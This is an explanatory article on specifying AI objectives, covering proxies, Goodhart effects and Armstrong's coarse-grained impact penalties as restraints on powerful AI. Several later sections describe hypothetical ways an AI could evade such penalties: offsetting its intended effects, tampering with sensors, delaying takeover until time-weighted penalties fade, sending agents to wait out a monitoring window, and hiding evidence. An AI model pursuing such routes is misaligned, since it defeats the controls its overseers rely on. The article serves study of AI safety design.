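# When an AI's objective needs exact definitions and when a rough measure is enough

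## Why would an AI's objective need exact definitions?

An AI system's objective is the rule that scores what happens, and the system looks for actions that score well. The objective can be a utility function, which gives a number to a whole outcome, or a reward function, which gives a number at each step, and the system tries to make the total large. Designers have to put what they want into terms a machine can compute, and those terms rarely match what they want. AI safety researchers have traditionally concluded that every term in a powerful AI's objective must be exactly right. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that measures meant only to restrain an AI are an exception and can work even when their terms are badly defined.

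### Objectives, proxies and optimisation pressure

Suppose a school buys a tutoring program to help its pupils understand maths. No program can measure understanding directly, so the developers have this one maximise marks in a weekly quiz. Understanding is the intended outcome, and the quiz mark is a proxy, a measurable quantity that an objective uses in place of what the designers want. The proxy is sensible because, in the term before the program arrives, pupils who understand more get higher marks, and a teacher can learn a good deal from a glance at the marks.

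If the program can only choose among three lesson plans that teachers have written, the plan with the best marks is probably the one that taught the most. If the program can write its own plans, some will drill only the ten types of question that come up in the quiz, and those will score higher. If it also has email and a login to the school's computers, the highest-scoring plan may be to send every pupil the answers the night before, or to edit the marks. The objective is the same in all three cases, but the optimisation pressure, meaning how thoroughly the program searches for actions that score well, has increased.

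Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describe the simplest model of this search. It is the mathematical operation arg max, which takes a function from actions to scores and returns the action with the highest score:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a M(a)$$

Here $M$ is the proxy and $a$ ranges over everything the agent could do. The formula has no term for how the score came about. Errors in the proxy also have unequal effects. If the quiz underrates a good lesson, the program passes over it and the school loses a little, but if the quiz overrates a bad lesson by enough, the pupils get that lesson. One such error is enough to determine the result, even if the proxy is right about a million other plans, because the search returns the plan with the highest score.

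### The case for getting every term right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concluded that the definitions must be exact. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), he distinguished two ways a well-meaning designer can fail. In a philosophical failure, the designer picks the wrong target. In a technical failure, the code runs as written but doesn't do what its programmer believes it does.

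Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard suggested that engineers first build machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then hard-wire the result as the values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky asked how a network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones would classify a tiny picture of a smiley-face. If the network classed it as a smile, a superintelligent AI with that network for its values might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley-faces.

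In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky cared more for dramatic effect than for truth, and that he had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework for training by reward, with one particular kind of neural network. Yudkowsky's blog post *Magical Categories* (2008) quotes a further reply, in which Hibbard says that anyone able to build a superintelligence will also be able to build the recognition he had in mind. Yudkowsky answered that a young AI cannot make molecular smiley-faces, so its trainers never get to mark one as "not a smile", and that once it can make them, their corrections come too late. The argument seems to depend on this step. Better recognition alone does not solve the problem, because engineers can measure accuracy only on cases that somebody has thought to test, and a system with this fault looks sound as long as its circumstances stay the same.

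The chapter's argument depends on how much a process can search and what it scores, and very little on how intelligence is defined. Another critical post, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, objects that arguments of this family rely on a strange definition of intelligence, since a brilliant machine would surely see that smiley-faces were not the point. But Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of the same chapter, treats AIs as one region in a much larger space of optimisation processes. That space also includes natural selection, which builds intricate machinery without a mind.

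The same worry appears in stories about genies who grant wishes to the letter. The Open-Source Wish Project, a short-lived online effort, tried to word common wishes, such as wealth and long life, so tightly that no genie could twist them. Version 1.1 of its wish for immortality includes a body that heals three standard deviations faster than average for the medicine available, and protection from any illness that would disable the wisher for more than ten days in a row or fifteen in a year. The project was based on the assumption that loopholes are drafting faults that more drafting would fix.

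*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) argues that trying to define an objective exactly is futile. It imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which repeatedly resets time until the outcome its user specified happens. A man in a wheelchair, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, points the device at a photograph of her and asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he adds a clause against explosions, she falls from a second-floor window and breaks her neck. Each patch rules out only one path to the specified outcome, and the man cannot list the others because a human rescuer would never consider most of them. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

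When people in this debate ask for an exact definition, they mean one that agrees with the intended outcome in every case. A definition can be precise in the ordinary sense without doing this. The man's wish was precise, because distance from the centre of a building is a number that a 3D scanner can measure. But he wanted his mother alive, unhurt and not terrified, and her distance from the building did not guarantee that.

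The argument applies even to an AI that understands people well. The post is about how much information it takes to say what humans value, and so about how much an AI's own goals would have to contain. In a May 2024 note, Yudkowsky wrote that readers had misrepresented it as a claim that a superintelligence would struggle to understand or predict human values. An AI might know that the man would hate the explosion, but that knowledge won't affect what it does if the score leaves out his reaction.

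The Outcome Pump is a thought experiment about a device that can bring about practically any outcome, and its force depends on that power. When there were only three lesson plans to choose from, the quiz was a good enough measure. But the thought experiment does show that a definition has to get more things right with each new thing the optimiser can do.

### Goodhart's law

Economists had met a similar problem with targets for human institutions. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) opens with the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give a little narrower definition that is useful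 for AI. They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They add that the effect matters more when the proxy is optimised more powerfully, which is why they think AI is especially exposed to it.

Their paper builds on a blog post, Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), which distinguishes four mechanisms.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind. Suppose the proxy equals the goal plus some random error. Selecting for a high proxy then selects for both the goal and the error. The lesson plan with the best marks of the term probably worked well, and probably also benefited from the questions that happened to come up. The school should expect a little less from it next term but should still choose it, because in this simple case a higher mark remains the better bet. That may be why one response, *Some Comments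 on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, denies that this mechanism is Goodhart's law at all. How much harm random error can do depends on how the errors are distributed.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy far outside the range where it was observed to track the goal. Among ordinary pupils, those who do more past papers understand more maths, but a pupil who does only past papers for a year may understand very little. Garrabrant gives the example of height as a proxy for basketball skill, which fails for the tallest man on record, who was 8 feet 11 inches and needed leg braces to walk.

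Causal Goodhart arises when a proxy is correlated with the goal, but the optimiser raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, students who understand a subject tend to get better marks, but a tutor that emails them the answers raises their marks without improving their understanding. In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good example from AI. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical one involving reward models, which developers train to predict how people would rate a chatbot's answers. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. A chatbot optimised to score highly on that model would then write longer answers that are no better.

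The last mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, needs a second agent with aims of its own, such as pupils who want the prize for top marks and copy from one another. In a well-known and possibly legendary case, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. Demski and Garrabrant think an AI on its own is also at risk, because a search over a large and rich enough space will come across candidates that are themselves adversarial strategies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because its models were not powerful enough, and warned that its results might not hold for models that were.

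Demski and Garrabrant give a rough order in which the mechanisms appear as optimisation grows stronger: regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. Testing a proxy under weak optimisation may therefore reveal only the mild regressional failure, and the proxy may then fail with little or no warning under a stronger optimiser.

### A proxy as a goal and a proxy as a penalty

In every case so far the agent's task was to push the proxy up. Designers can also use a proxy to hold an agent back. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, note that much work on controlling AI had tried to construct goals that stay safe even when the AI is very powerful. They look instead for a general notion of low impact, which would keep a powerful AI from changing the world extensively even if its goal were simple or dangerous. The measure of impact then enters the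 objective as a penalty, a term that designers subtract from the score:

$$S(a) = T(a) - \lambda D(a)$$

$T$ is the score on the task, $D$ is how far a measured quantity departs from a baseline, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that departure is penalized. The baseline is the course of events that the designers compare the AI's effects against. In the version that the reference article *low impact* describes, it is what would have happened if the AI had done nothing.

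Suppose the school now worries that the program will keep pupils up all night, so it estimates their sleep by recording how long each pupil's phone lies still. This is a poor definition of sleep, since a pupil reading a novel in bed counts as asleep. It would be a bad goal, because a program told to maximise it could have the school lock every phone in a cupboard, and the pupils would be recorded as sleeping around the clock. But it might work well as a penalty. The program's score would fall if the phones lay still for much more or much less time than they would have without it, and a plan to drill pupils by phone until three in the morning would change that time a great deal. The measure doesn't have to define sleep accurately for this purpose, as long as it changes when the program misbehaves.

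A proxy used as a goal must be accurate for every outcome the optimiser can bring about, or at least must never rate a bad outcome above every good one. The requirement is weaker for a proxy used as a penalty. For each harmful action, the penalty for departing from the baseline must be large enough that the action scores below some acceptable alternative. Doing nothing (the null action) is usually one such alternative. The proxy can be wrong about nearly everything else. If it also penalises harmless actions, the agent becomes less useful, but that is a different kind of problem from a catastrophe.

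Engineers often settle for rough claims. Yudkowsky accepts calculating that a bridge will carry at least 30 tons without knowing the exact weight it would bear. But he adds that proving even this vague claim rigorously may take much of the same theory as the exact calculation.

That caution also applies to the penalty. Less is required of it, but it must still respond to every harmful action the agent can take, and it is part of the score the agent maximises. If the program can post paper worksheets for pupils to finish at midnight, the phones stay still and the penalty stays at zero. It is unclear whether a badly defined quantity will still change when an AI behaves badly if the AI scores highest by finding plans that don't change it.

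## How can a measure restrain an AI when its terms are badly defined?

If designers apply the same wrong definition of a quantity to both the AI's world and the baseline, much of the error cancels out. Any remaining difference still shows that the AI has changed something. Armstrong made this argument in a 2012 comment thread, using iron as his example.

### The argument about iron

The thread is under a blog post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, in which Armstrong (2012) asked for help turning an intuition into a formula. If a superintelligent AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips, its goal is the most important fact anyone could know about the future, and the name of the next US president hardly matters. But if an AI has little impact, its goal should be fairly unimportant, and the world should look much as it would have without the AI. Armstrong wanted a number for this "reduced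 impact" that designers could build into an AI's motivation. A formula that measures how much an agent changes the world, and that designers use as a penalty, is now called an impact measure.

One of Armstrong's suggestions was to list a huge number of measurements and treat possible worlds as the same if they agree on all of them, whatever else differs. This is called coarse-graining. The list might include the GDP of every country, the sewage pumped through every city, ticket prices for travelling circuses and the number of funny cat pictures people view each minute. Armstrong likened it to a "proxy measure of human survival" from *Thinking inside the box*, an article on question-answering AIs that he wrote with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Circus ticket prices are on the list because an AI that seized control of the world would probably disturb them, or at least something else on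 the list, and not because anyone especially wants to protect them.

Yudkowsky objected that a powerful AI would use its power to hold the variables steady. Armstrong replied that his list would include iron in the upper atmosphere, the Dow Jones average, air pressure and a million more variables, so that at least one would register an AI behaving badly even if nobody had foreseen how. A commenter who had dismissed the idea as buzzwords withdrew that criticism but compared the idea to the Open-Source Wish Project. The commenter also argued that if engineers could make an AI care about the concentration of iron itself, rather than the reading on an iron sensor or the AI's own estimate, they would already have done much of the work of making it care about human preferences.

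Armstrong disagreed, replying that iron is much easier to define than love and that, given basic quantum mechanics, he could probably write the definition himself in a few weeks. To define "Earth's atmosphere", he would only need to add a sensible notion of position. He added that the definition of iron didn't have to be perfect. If it turned out to describe something slightly different from iron, it would still be useful as long as it measured "something present in the atmosphere that could diverge given a bad AI".

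He also rejected the comparison with wishes. A person who wishes for immortality has one thing in mind and keeps failing to put it into words, so the wording grows longer as the gaps appear. With coarse-graining the individual measures are fairly precise, and the vague part is how they add up to a restraint. Armstrong was certain he could find a loophole in any wish for immortality, but with a few million constraints he wouldn't know where to begin. (This is only weak evidence about what a much cleverer searcher would find.)

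Another commenter pointed out that a variable in a program is connected to sensors, not directly to iron atoms, and that an AI could tamper with the sensors or with its own beliefs about them. Armstrong conceded that the method probably fails if the AI lacks a decent ontology (the set of things and properties it uses to model the world). So the method can tolerate a definition of "iron" that picks out the wrong substance, but the definition must pick out some substance in the air rather than a number in the AI's memory that the AI can overwrite.

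### The world with the AI switched off

To compare the world with and without the AI, designers have to say what "without" means. *The mathematics of reduced impact* used two AIs to define it. A master AI's only action was to write the source code of a disciple AI, which would then act in the world. The code passed through a wire, where a random event usually let it through but occasionally erased it, and the master compared the futures that would follow from each outcome.

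Armstrong and Levinstein simplified this to one AI and one switch. The signal that turns the AI on travels along a wire through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. $X$ is the event that the signal arrives, and $\neg X$ is the event that it doesn't, so the AI stays off. The baseline is the future given $\neg X$. The noise makes it physically possible that the AI never comes on, so what would follow has ordinary probabilities. The designers can make the chance of blocking as small as they like, because the probability of an outcome given $\neg X$ doesn't depend on how likely $\neg X$ was.

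The baseline has some problems. If the signal failed, people would suspect a fault and try again, so the world with the AI "off" would soon contain a working AI. Armstrong and Levinstein refer to separate techniques for making the AI disregard this. They would also put the AI in a sealed box so that people can't see whether it is running, and it can change the world only through its decisions, not by merely existing. They rely on the penalty, not the box, to confine the AI.

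The AI then maximises

$$U = u - \mu R$$

This is the same subtraction as before in the paper's notation, where $u$ is the task score, $R$ is the penalty and $\mu$ is the penalty's weight.

The designers can't compute $R$ by comparing whole worlds. Every complete description of a world either includes a running AI or doesn't, so each one has probability zero on one side of the comparison. Besides, any action rearranges atoms everywhere, and it matters little if the atoms of the US president sit slightly to the left of where they would have been. Coarse-graining deals with both problems. Let $V$ be the list of values that a world gives to the chosen variables. The paper's examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, out of millions or billions. Worlds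 with the same $V$ form one cell, and the penalty is

$$R = \max_v \left| P(V = v \mid X) - P(V = v \mid \neg X) \right|$$

For each cell, the AI estimates how likely the world is to end up there if the AI is on and how likely if it is off. $R$ is the largest gap between the two estimates across all cells. It is zero if the estimates agree for every cell, and it can never exceed 1 because it is a difference between two probabilities, although Armstrong and Levinstein describe the penalty in general as having no upper bound.

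Because the AI estimates these probabilities in advance, accidental effects add little to $R$. Suppose it serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast on election day. This leads the voter to pick Alice over Bob, and Alice wins by one vote. The effect is large, but the AI could not have foreseen it. Its estimate of Alice's chances is the same on both sides of the comparison, so $R$ does not change. An AI that planned to swing the election would expect a difference and would be penalized for it.

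### Why a wrong definition can drop out

Suppose the designers want the closing numbers of the stock exchange and, lacking anything better, define them as the output of one particular wire. This is a hopeless definition of share prices, because in a world without the exchange the wire carries blank signals, noise or something else. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that it still works as a variable in the penalty. Worlds in which an exchange sends prices down the wire fall into the same cells whether the AI is on or off, and so do worlds in which it sends nothing.

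The formula for $R$ twice uses the quantity that the definition picks out, rather than the one the designers had in mind, so the two don't need to be equal. How much a mistake in the definition matters depends on how it affects the cells.

Some measurement errors change only the labels on the cells. If an instrument reads double the true amount of iron, it does so whether the AI is on or off. Each cell still holds the same worlds, so $R$ is exactly what it would be with a perfect instrument. The same is true of any error that gives different readings for different amounts.

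Other mistakes merge cells that ought to be separate. An instrument that sticks at its highest reading gives the same result for a lot of iron and a catastrophic amount, so if the air is already near that level, the penalty can miss a large increase. A definition can also include too much. If "iron" turns out to mean iron plus nickel, the measure may change when the amount of iron doesn't. That could penalize the AI for harmless work, or for a harmful plan that a measure of iron alone would have missed. The measure would also miss any plan that adds as much iron as it removes nickel.

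If the same wire defined a goal, the error would not cancel, and an AI told to raise the closing numbers could just put a voltage on the wire. Cheating the penalty would take deliberate work, because the AI would have to send down the wire the same signal the wire would have carried anyway.

In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, a 2013 follow-up to the original post, Armstrong called a different proposal from that post, rather than coarse-graining, the most promising. It would compare how much an observer learns about the future from the AI's existence with how much they learn from all the other evidence. If the AI has little impact, learning that someone built it should barely change the observer's predictions. The proposal's advantage is that nobody has to choose or define variables. But Armstrong admitted in the 2012 post that he had no clear way to measure how important a piece of evidence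 is, so the proposal still needs a definition of importance.

### How much error the penalty can absorb

To see how wrong a definition can be, it helps to put in some numbers, which here are only illustrative. The AI's task is to make a thousand paperclips, and its score $u$ rises from 0 to 1 as it approaches a thousand and then stops. It has three options:

- a modest plan, which runs one machine in one factory and will very probably finish ($u = 0.98$, $R = 0.01$)
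- a takeover, which seizes the world's factories to make completely sure ($u = 1$, $R = 0.5$)
- the null action ($u = 0$, $R = 0$)

The modest plan beats the null action if $0.98 - 0.01\mu > 0$, so $\mu$ must be below 98. It beats the takeover if $0.98 - 0.01\mu > 1 - 0.5\mu$, so $\mu$ must be above about 0.04. The upper limit is about 2,400 times the lower one, so the designers don't need an exact value for $\mu$ either. The table shows how this range changes when a bad definition makes the measure less responsive to the takeover, or when the task score has no ceiling.

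| Takeover's task score $u$ | Takeover's penalty $R$ | Values of $\mu$ at which the modest plan wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | about 0.04 to 98 |
| 1 | 0.1 | about 0.22 to 98 |
| 1 | 0.005 | none |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | none |

When the takeover's $R$ falls to 0.005, it has both a better task score and a smaller penalty than the modest plan, so the AI prefers it to that plan whatever the weight $\mu$. A $\mu$ above 200 would still prevent the takeover, but only by making the AI do nothing. If the task score is unbounded, the AI does nothing once $\mu$ passes two million, and below that it takes over, at best by a less profitable route.

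The general rule follows from the same two inequalities. Write $m$ for the modest plan and $t$ for the takeover, which has the higher task score. Some value of $\mu$ makes the AI choose the modest plan exactly when

$$\frac{R_t}{R_m} > \frac{u_t}{u_m}$$

For some $\mu$ to work, going from permitted work to harm must increase the measure by a larger factor than it increases the task score. In the example, the task score rises by a factor of only 1.02. The definition could therefore be wrong enough about iron to reduce the takeover's $R$ from 0.5 to just over 0.0102, a loss of almost 98%, and some $\mu$ would still work.

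Nearly all of that room comes from the task being easy. In the thread, Armstrong explained that with an easy goal the AI can only "squeeze a little bit more out by taking over everything", so a small deviation in the penalty is enough to deter it. If the takeover were worth a million, the measure would have to be over a million times larger for the takeover than for the modest plan. Since $R$ cannot exceed 1, its value for the modest plan would have to be almost zero.

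The null action gives a second kind of protection, which doesn't depend on anyone having thought of a modest plan. A commenter whom others in the thread call Paul (probably the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom the post thanks for help) pointed out that an AI that has a score between 0 and 1 and the option of doing nothing will never accept an expected penalty above 1. Any plan with a larger penalty scores below zero, while doing nothing scores zero. With $\mu = 10$, this rules out every plan whose $R$ is more than 0.1, including plans nobody has imagined.

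This only works if the AI incurs almost no penalty for doing nothing. Another commenter noted that a silent AI isn't quite the same as one that never came on, because its disappointed makers would build something else, and that might change the world more than most answers the AI could have given. One reply was to move the random event, so that it occasionally blanks the AI's output instead of blocking its start. Provided the makers destroy all traces of the AI's reasoning, they react to a chosen silence exactly as they would to an accidental one, and the AI incurs no penalty for it.

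### Finding a safe weight

In the example, both values of $R$ were known. Real designers would have to find $\mu$ by trial. The obvious method is to start with a $\mu$ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein don't think this is especially safe. The designers might lower $\mu$ a million times with no result, and the next step might take the AI from doing nothing to acting dangerously, skipping the useful range.

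There may not even be a safe value of $\mu$ to step over. News that an AI had done anything at all might affect AI research, economic policy and philosophy, in which case even the modest plan would have a large predictable impact. Suppose the news coverage raises the plan's $R$ from 0.01 to 0.5, the same as the takeover's. The AI then does nothing at any $\mu$ above 2 and takes over at any $\mu$ below 2. The designers couldn't tell from its behaviour at 2.1 that it would take over at 1.9.

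In a later, more hopeful forum post, the researcher Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout, claims that four numbers are enough to set the impact level so that an agent picks a reasonable, non-catastrophic plan on the first try. The comments give a simple condition for one class of cases, again a ratio: the first catastrophe worth choosing has $1 + \alpha$ times the impact of the first reasonable plan worth choosing. The range of $\mu$ above also depends on four numbers, the $u$ and $R$ of the modest plan and of the takeover. The takeover's numbers are harder to get, because designers can try out a modest plan but would have to trust an estimate for the takeover.

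Armstrong and Levinstein's own way forward is to exempt the effects that people want. They reason that it is much easier to describe one good outcome than every bad one. If the AI is to send a message $O$, for example, designers can compare only worlds in which the same message goes out:

$$R = \max_v \left| P(V = v \mid X, O) - P(V = v \mid \neg X, O) \right|$$

A backup system sends a random message if the AI is off, so $O$ is possible whether the AI is on or off. The penalty now covers everything except the contents of the message. It blocks the AI's other routes to influence, but the message could be just as dangerous as before.

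The designers deal with the message by using another loosely defined proxy. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random choice replaces its pick if the AI is off. If the chosen stock has outperformed all the others a year later, the owners announce that the advice was good. The designers condition on this announcement instead of the message. The announcement has a probability of 1 in 1,000 with the AI off and may be very likely with it on, but the world that follows must look like one in which somebody got lucky.

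An announcement is a crude stand-in for getting rich, and the paper warns that telling an AI to make the announcement happen would be very dangerous. But the announcement is a fair sign of success in a world with no AI to fake it, and the penalty discourages the AI from making its own world differ from that one. Much as in the iron argument, the designers can rely on a rough proxy in the baseline because nothing there is optimising it.

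Even when a penalty works with loosely defined terms, designers still need to specify the AI's goal carefully. In another of the paper's schemes, two AIs, Alice and Bob, work out where to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Alice supplies the x-coordinate and Bob the y-coordinate, and each one's objective covers only worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so each can give a correct answer while counting as low-impact, and together they deflect the asteroid. In a comment on *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (Armstrong, 2017), the note that announced the paper, Vanessa Kosoy objected to the phrase "correct x-coordinate". She wrote that if people have a formal model of the laser and the asteroid, they can solve the problem by building a safe mathematical oracle. If the AI has to work out the physics for itself, the "correct" coordinate might be one that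 affects the world by some unintended mechanism.

### One alarm among many variables

A long list of variables is no use if the ones that stay the same hide the one that changes. Armstrong compared this to a guard who reports that no camera has seen an intruder, "except for camera 5, which is broken for some reason". He wanted two worlds that differ only in the metal in the upper atmosphere to count as entirely different, as if every variable had changed. Cells achieve this because a change in any variable moves the world to another cell.

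However, taking the largest gap in any one cell's probability between AI on and AI off can undo it. Suppose there are two variables, iron and some unrelated noise that takes any of 1,000 values with equal probability. Iron is certain to be normal with the AI off and high with the AI on, a difference any observer would notice. But each cell combines an iron level with a noise value, so turning the AI on changes the probability of each of the 1,000 normal-iron cells from 0.001 to zero, and of each of the 1,000 high-iron cells from zero to 0.001. The largest gap, and therefore the whole penalty, is 0.001.

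A better formula adds the gaps up. Total variation distance is half the sum of the gaps over all cells:

$$D_{TV} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_v \left| P(V = v \mid X) - P(V = v \mid \neg X) \right|$$

The total variation distance here is half of 2,000 times 0.001, which is 1, its highest possible value. The choice of formula determines what the AI does. With $\mu = 10$, a takeover that shifts the iron scores 0.99 under the largest-gap formula, which is higher than a modest plan's 0.98 even if the modest plan has no penalty. Under total variation distance, the takeover scores −9.

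Designers could offset the dilution with a larger $\mu$, but only if they knew how much noise there was. A second noise variable of the same kind would cut the largest gap to one in a million. The design also calls for noise, because Armstrong wanted variables so chaotic that the AI could not predict small changes in them, though it could still predict large ones. This was meant to let a useful AI have small effects without a significant penalty, but the largest-gap formula lets it have large effects without one too.

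This looks like a fault in one formula rather than in the approach. The 2012 post suggested summing or integrating the differences, which gives twice the total variation distance and would have detected the change in iron. Armstrong and Levinstein themselves say that softer versions of the maximum could work. Designers might also compute the gap for each variable separately and take the largest. The gap for iron alone is 1, but separate checks would miss a plan that changed only how the variables vary together.

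### Catching the AI in time

The iron argument, then, depends on the following conditions:

1. Harm increases the measure by a larger factor than it increases the task score, compared with permitted work.
2. A large change in one variable is enough to produce a large penalty, however steady the others are.
3. The task score has an upper limit, and harmless work gets close to it.
4. The AI can always do nothing, at almost no penalty.
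5. The AI's plan shows up in the measures before the AI controls them.

Timing is the hardest of these to guarantee with a formula. Armstrong and Levinstein accept in a footnote that an extremely powerful AI could gain control of the world and then set the variables to any values it wanted. A penalty based only on the final state would therefore fail. They say coarse-graining is meant to catch the AI before it starts making sweeping changes.

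In the thread under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong proposed measuring the deviation at every moment and taking the largest. An AI that seized the world and later put every variable back would still be penalized for the deviation in between. A commenter replied that in a hundred million years the world will look very different simply because people used the AI for something, so the largest deviation would be huge even if the AI behaved perfectly. The commenter suggested weighting deviations by $e^{-t}$, where $t$ is the time elapsed.

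Later effects therefore incur a much smaller penalty. At $t = 10$, in whatever units the designers choose, even a complete change in the variables counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of the same change at the start, so an AI could delay its takeover until the penalty hardly mattered. Paul's version had a sharper cut-off, penalising only changes outside the AI's box over the next hour. He noted that the AI could send out minions to wait until the hour was up, but he thought it would be quite hard to do that without some predictable effect outside the box. If the measures detect that effect within the hour, the AI incurs a penalty before the takeover begins.

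## How could an AI keep the measures steady and still do harm?

An AI can avoid a penalty on departures from the baseline equally well by changing little or by changing a great deal and then making further changes that bring the measures back to the baseline. Many of the objections to Armstrong's argument describe an AI that does the second, and in some of them the penalty gives the AI its reason to do harm.

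### Cancelling the good effects

*Low impact*, an article on the reference site Arbital, describes an AI that is asked to cure cancer with as little other impact as possible. The AI cures cancer and then acts to keep the world's yearly number of deaths at what it would have been without the cure, a behavior called offsetting.

Say 60 million people would die in a given year without the AI, and the cure saves 10 million of them. The AI expects 50 million deaths if it is on and 60 million if it is off. No plausible forecasting error would make those look alike, so the gap in probability is close to its maximum of 1. If the AI also kills 10 million people, it expects 60 million deaths either way, and the gap for this variable disappears. The killing doesn't help with the cure, so an AI with no penalty on the gap would have no reason to do it.

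Adding variables could expose some harms, since a count of murders would change even if total deaths did not. But many variables would also change because of the cure, which lowers hospital incomes and raises the population, and each of these would give the AI another welcome effect to cancel.

Designers could instead exempt the effects they want, as Armstrong and Levinstein exempted the AI's message, but those effects are hard to specify. In Arbital's example, an AI paints every car pink. People should be free to notice, so designers might exempt whatever follows from the cars being pink. But if the paint consists of self-replicating nanomachines, the exemption also covers their spread across the planet. Designers could separate the two effects by asking which one is bad, but they adopted the penalty to avoid defining "bad".

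The article considers a test that doesn't mention good or bad, exempting an effect if most ways of doing the task would cause it. If the task is to paint something pink, the test would exempt the owner noticing the color, because nearly any pink paint would cause that, but it wouldn't exempt the paint replicating, because very little paint does. But the test would also exempt the radioactivity that a typical nuclear plant shutdown releases, when an AI shutting down a plant should release as little as it can. As a fallback, designers might list by hand the few welcome effects of a particular task. The AI could also report a plan's effects in order of size, so that its operators can decide about the large ones.

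A ban on all offsetting would also cause problems. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of these proposals, Naiff and Goel (2023) point out that a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again. They worry more about reversals long afterwards, when other people have made decisions that depend on the change.

Offsetting matters little for an AI that makes a thousand paperclips. The modest plan has a penalty of only 0.01, and the AI would probably disturb the world more by correcting its effects than by leaving them alone. The objection is much stronger when the task is meant to change something on the list.

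### Holding the world on its baseline course

Yudkowsky's objection in the thread under *The mathematics of reduced impact* concerned a penalty on changes to the whole world rather than to one statistic. Tiny disturbances can have large effects far away, as when a butterfly's wingbeat leads to a storm. He predicted that the AI would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel such effects and force the world back towards the course it would otherwise have taken. He thought a huge penalty of this kind would produce something that would "exert lots and lots of power".

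Arbital's article gives more examples of enforced stasis. One AI edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had stayed idle. Another spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies in its expected state. A third hides a weather-control system in its paint job, so that its next task won't disturb the weather.

Paul replied by pointing to the null action, which means the AI will accept a penalty of at most 1. The measures therefore only have to give massive nanotechnology a penalty greater than 1. Armstrong agreed that Yudkowsky's scenario would follow if none of the variables registered the nanotechnology and the penalty averaged deviations.

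The null action protects best before the AI has done anything. Once the AI has acted, stopping doesn't bring the penalty back to zero, because the difference it has already made remains. Intervening again may then score better than doing nothing. Armstrong's rule of counting the largest deviation at any moment removes the reward for undoing a past deviation, but the AI still gains by preventing a small deviation from growing.

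In 2013 Armstrong proposed a much stricter measure. *Reduced impact AI* imagines an examiner with almost unlimited computing power, who receives slightly noisy data on the position and velocity of every particle fifty years from now. The examiner looks for any sign that the AI ever ran. The AI has to estimate what the examiner would find, and its penalty is the expected value of

$$\frac{P(S \mid X, B)}{P(S \mid \neg X, B)}$$

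$S$ is the data and $B$ is background knowledge from before the AI was turned on. A ratio near 1 means the data are no evidence either way.

A commenter objected that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. Armstrong replied that it would have to return all the materials, recreate 49 years of art and engineering, and build people with false memories. It would also have to deal with the light that had already left carrying images of what happened. The AI could surround the solar system with mirrors, but would then have to hide them. The commenter suggested that dust from a shattered comet might hide the Earth instead, and proposed checking again at 60 years. Armstrong liked this and suggested examining the whole interval between.

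This reply is stronger than any based on a short list of variables, because an AI can restore a variable such as the price of a circus ticket but can't catch up with light that left decades ago.

An AI might also satisfy a measure by changing what it is compared with. *Reduced impact in practice* (Armstrong, 2014) describes an idea Armstrong developed with Yudkowsky, which compares a paperclip-making AI with a harmless program that computes digits of *e*. A superintelligence that samples random data fifty years later should need as much evidence to tell whether the AI ran as to tell whether the program ran. The AI could meet this standard by filling the universe with paperclips and with announcements that the program had run. Armstrong tentatively suggested counting evidence for the program only if it isn't also evidence for the AI.

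The 2013 ratio has another fault, which better mathematics can fix. Its denominator can come very close to zero, so the penalty has no upper limit. Arbital's article recalls Yudkowsky's alarm at a similar fraction. A one-in-a-billion chance of a penalty of a trillion adds 1,000 to the expected penalty, and an AI might neglect its task to reduce that chance. If the penalty can't exceed 1, the same chance adds at most a billionth.

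### Chaos and the AI's beliefs

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem of chaos with a story. A researcher asks an AI whether a computer program will ever halt. The AI answers "YES", and seeing the word makes the researcher sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida, imitating a hurricane as closely as it can.

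Paul's reply, like the example of the voter's apricots, relies on the fact that the penalty compares the AI's beliefs, not the worlds themselves. Suppose the researcher's sneeze completely reshuffles the weather, but Florida has a 10% chance of a hurricane whether or not the researcher sneezes. Armstrong's formula subtracts one 10% from the other, which gives zero.

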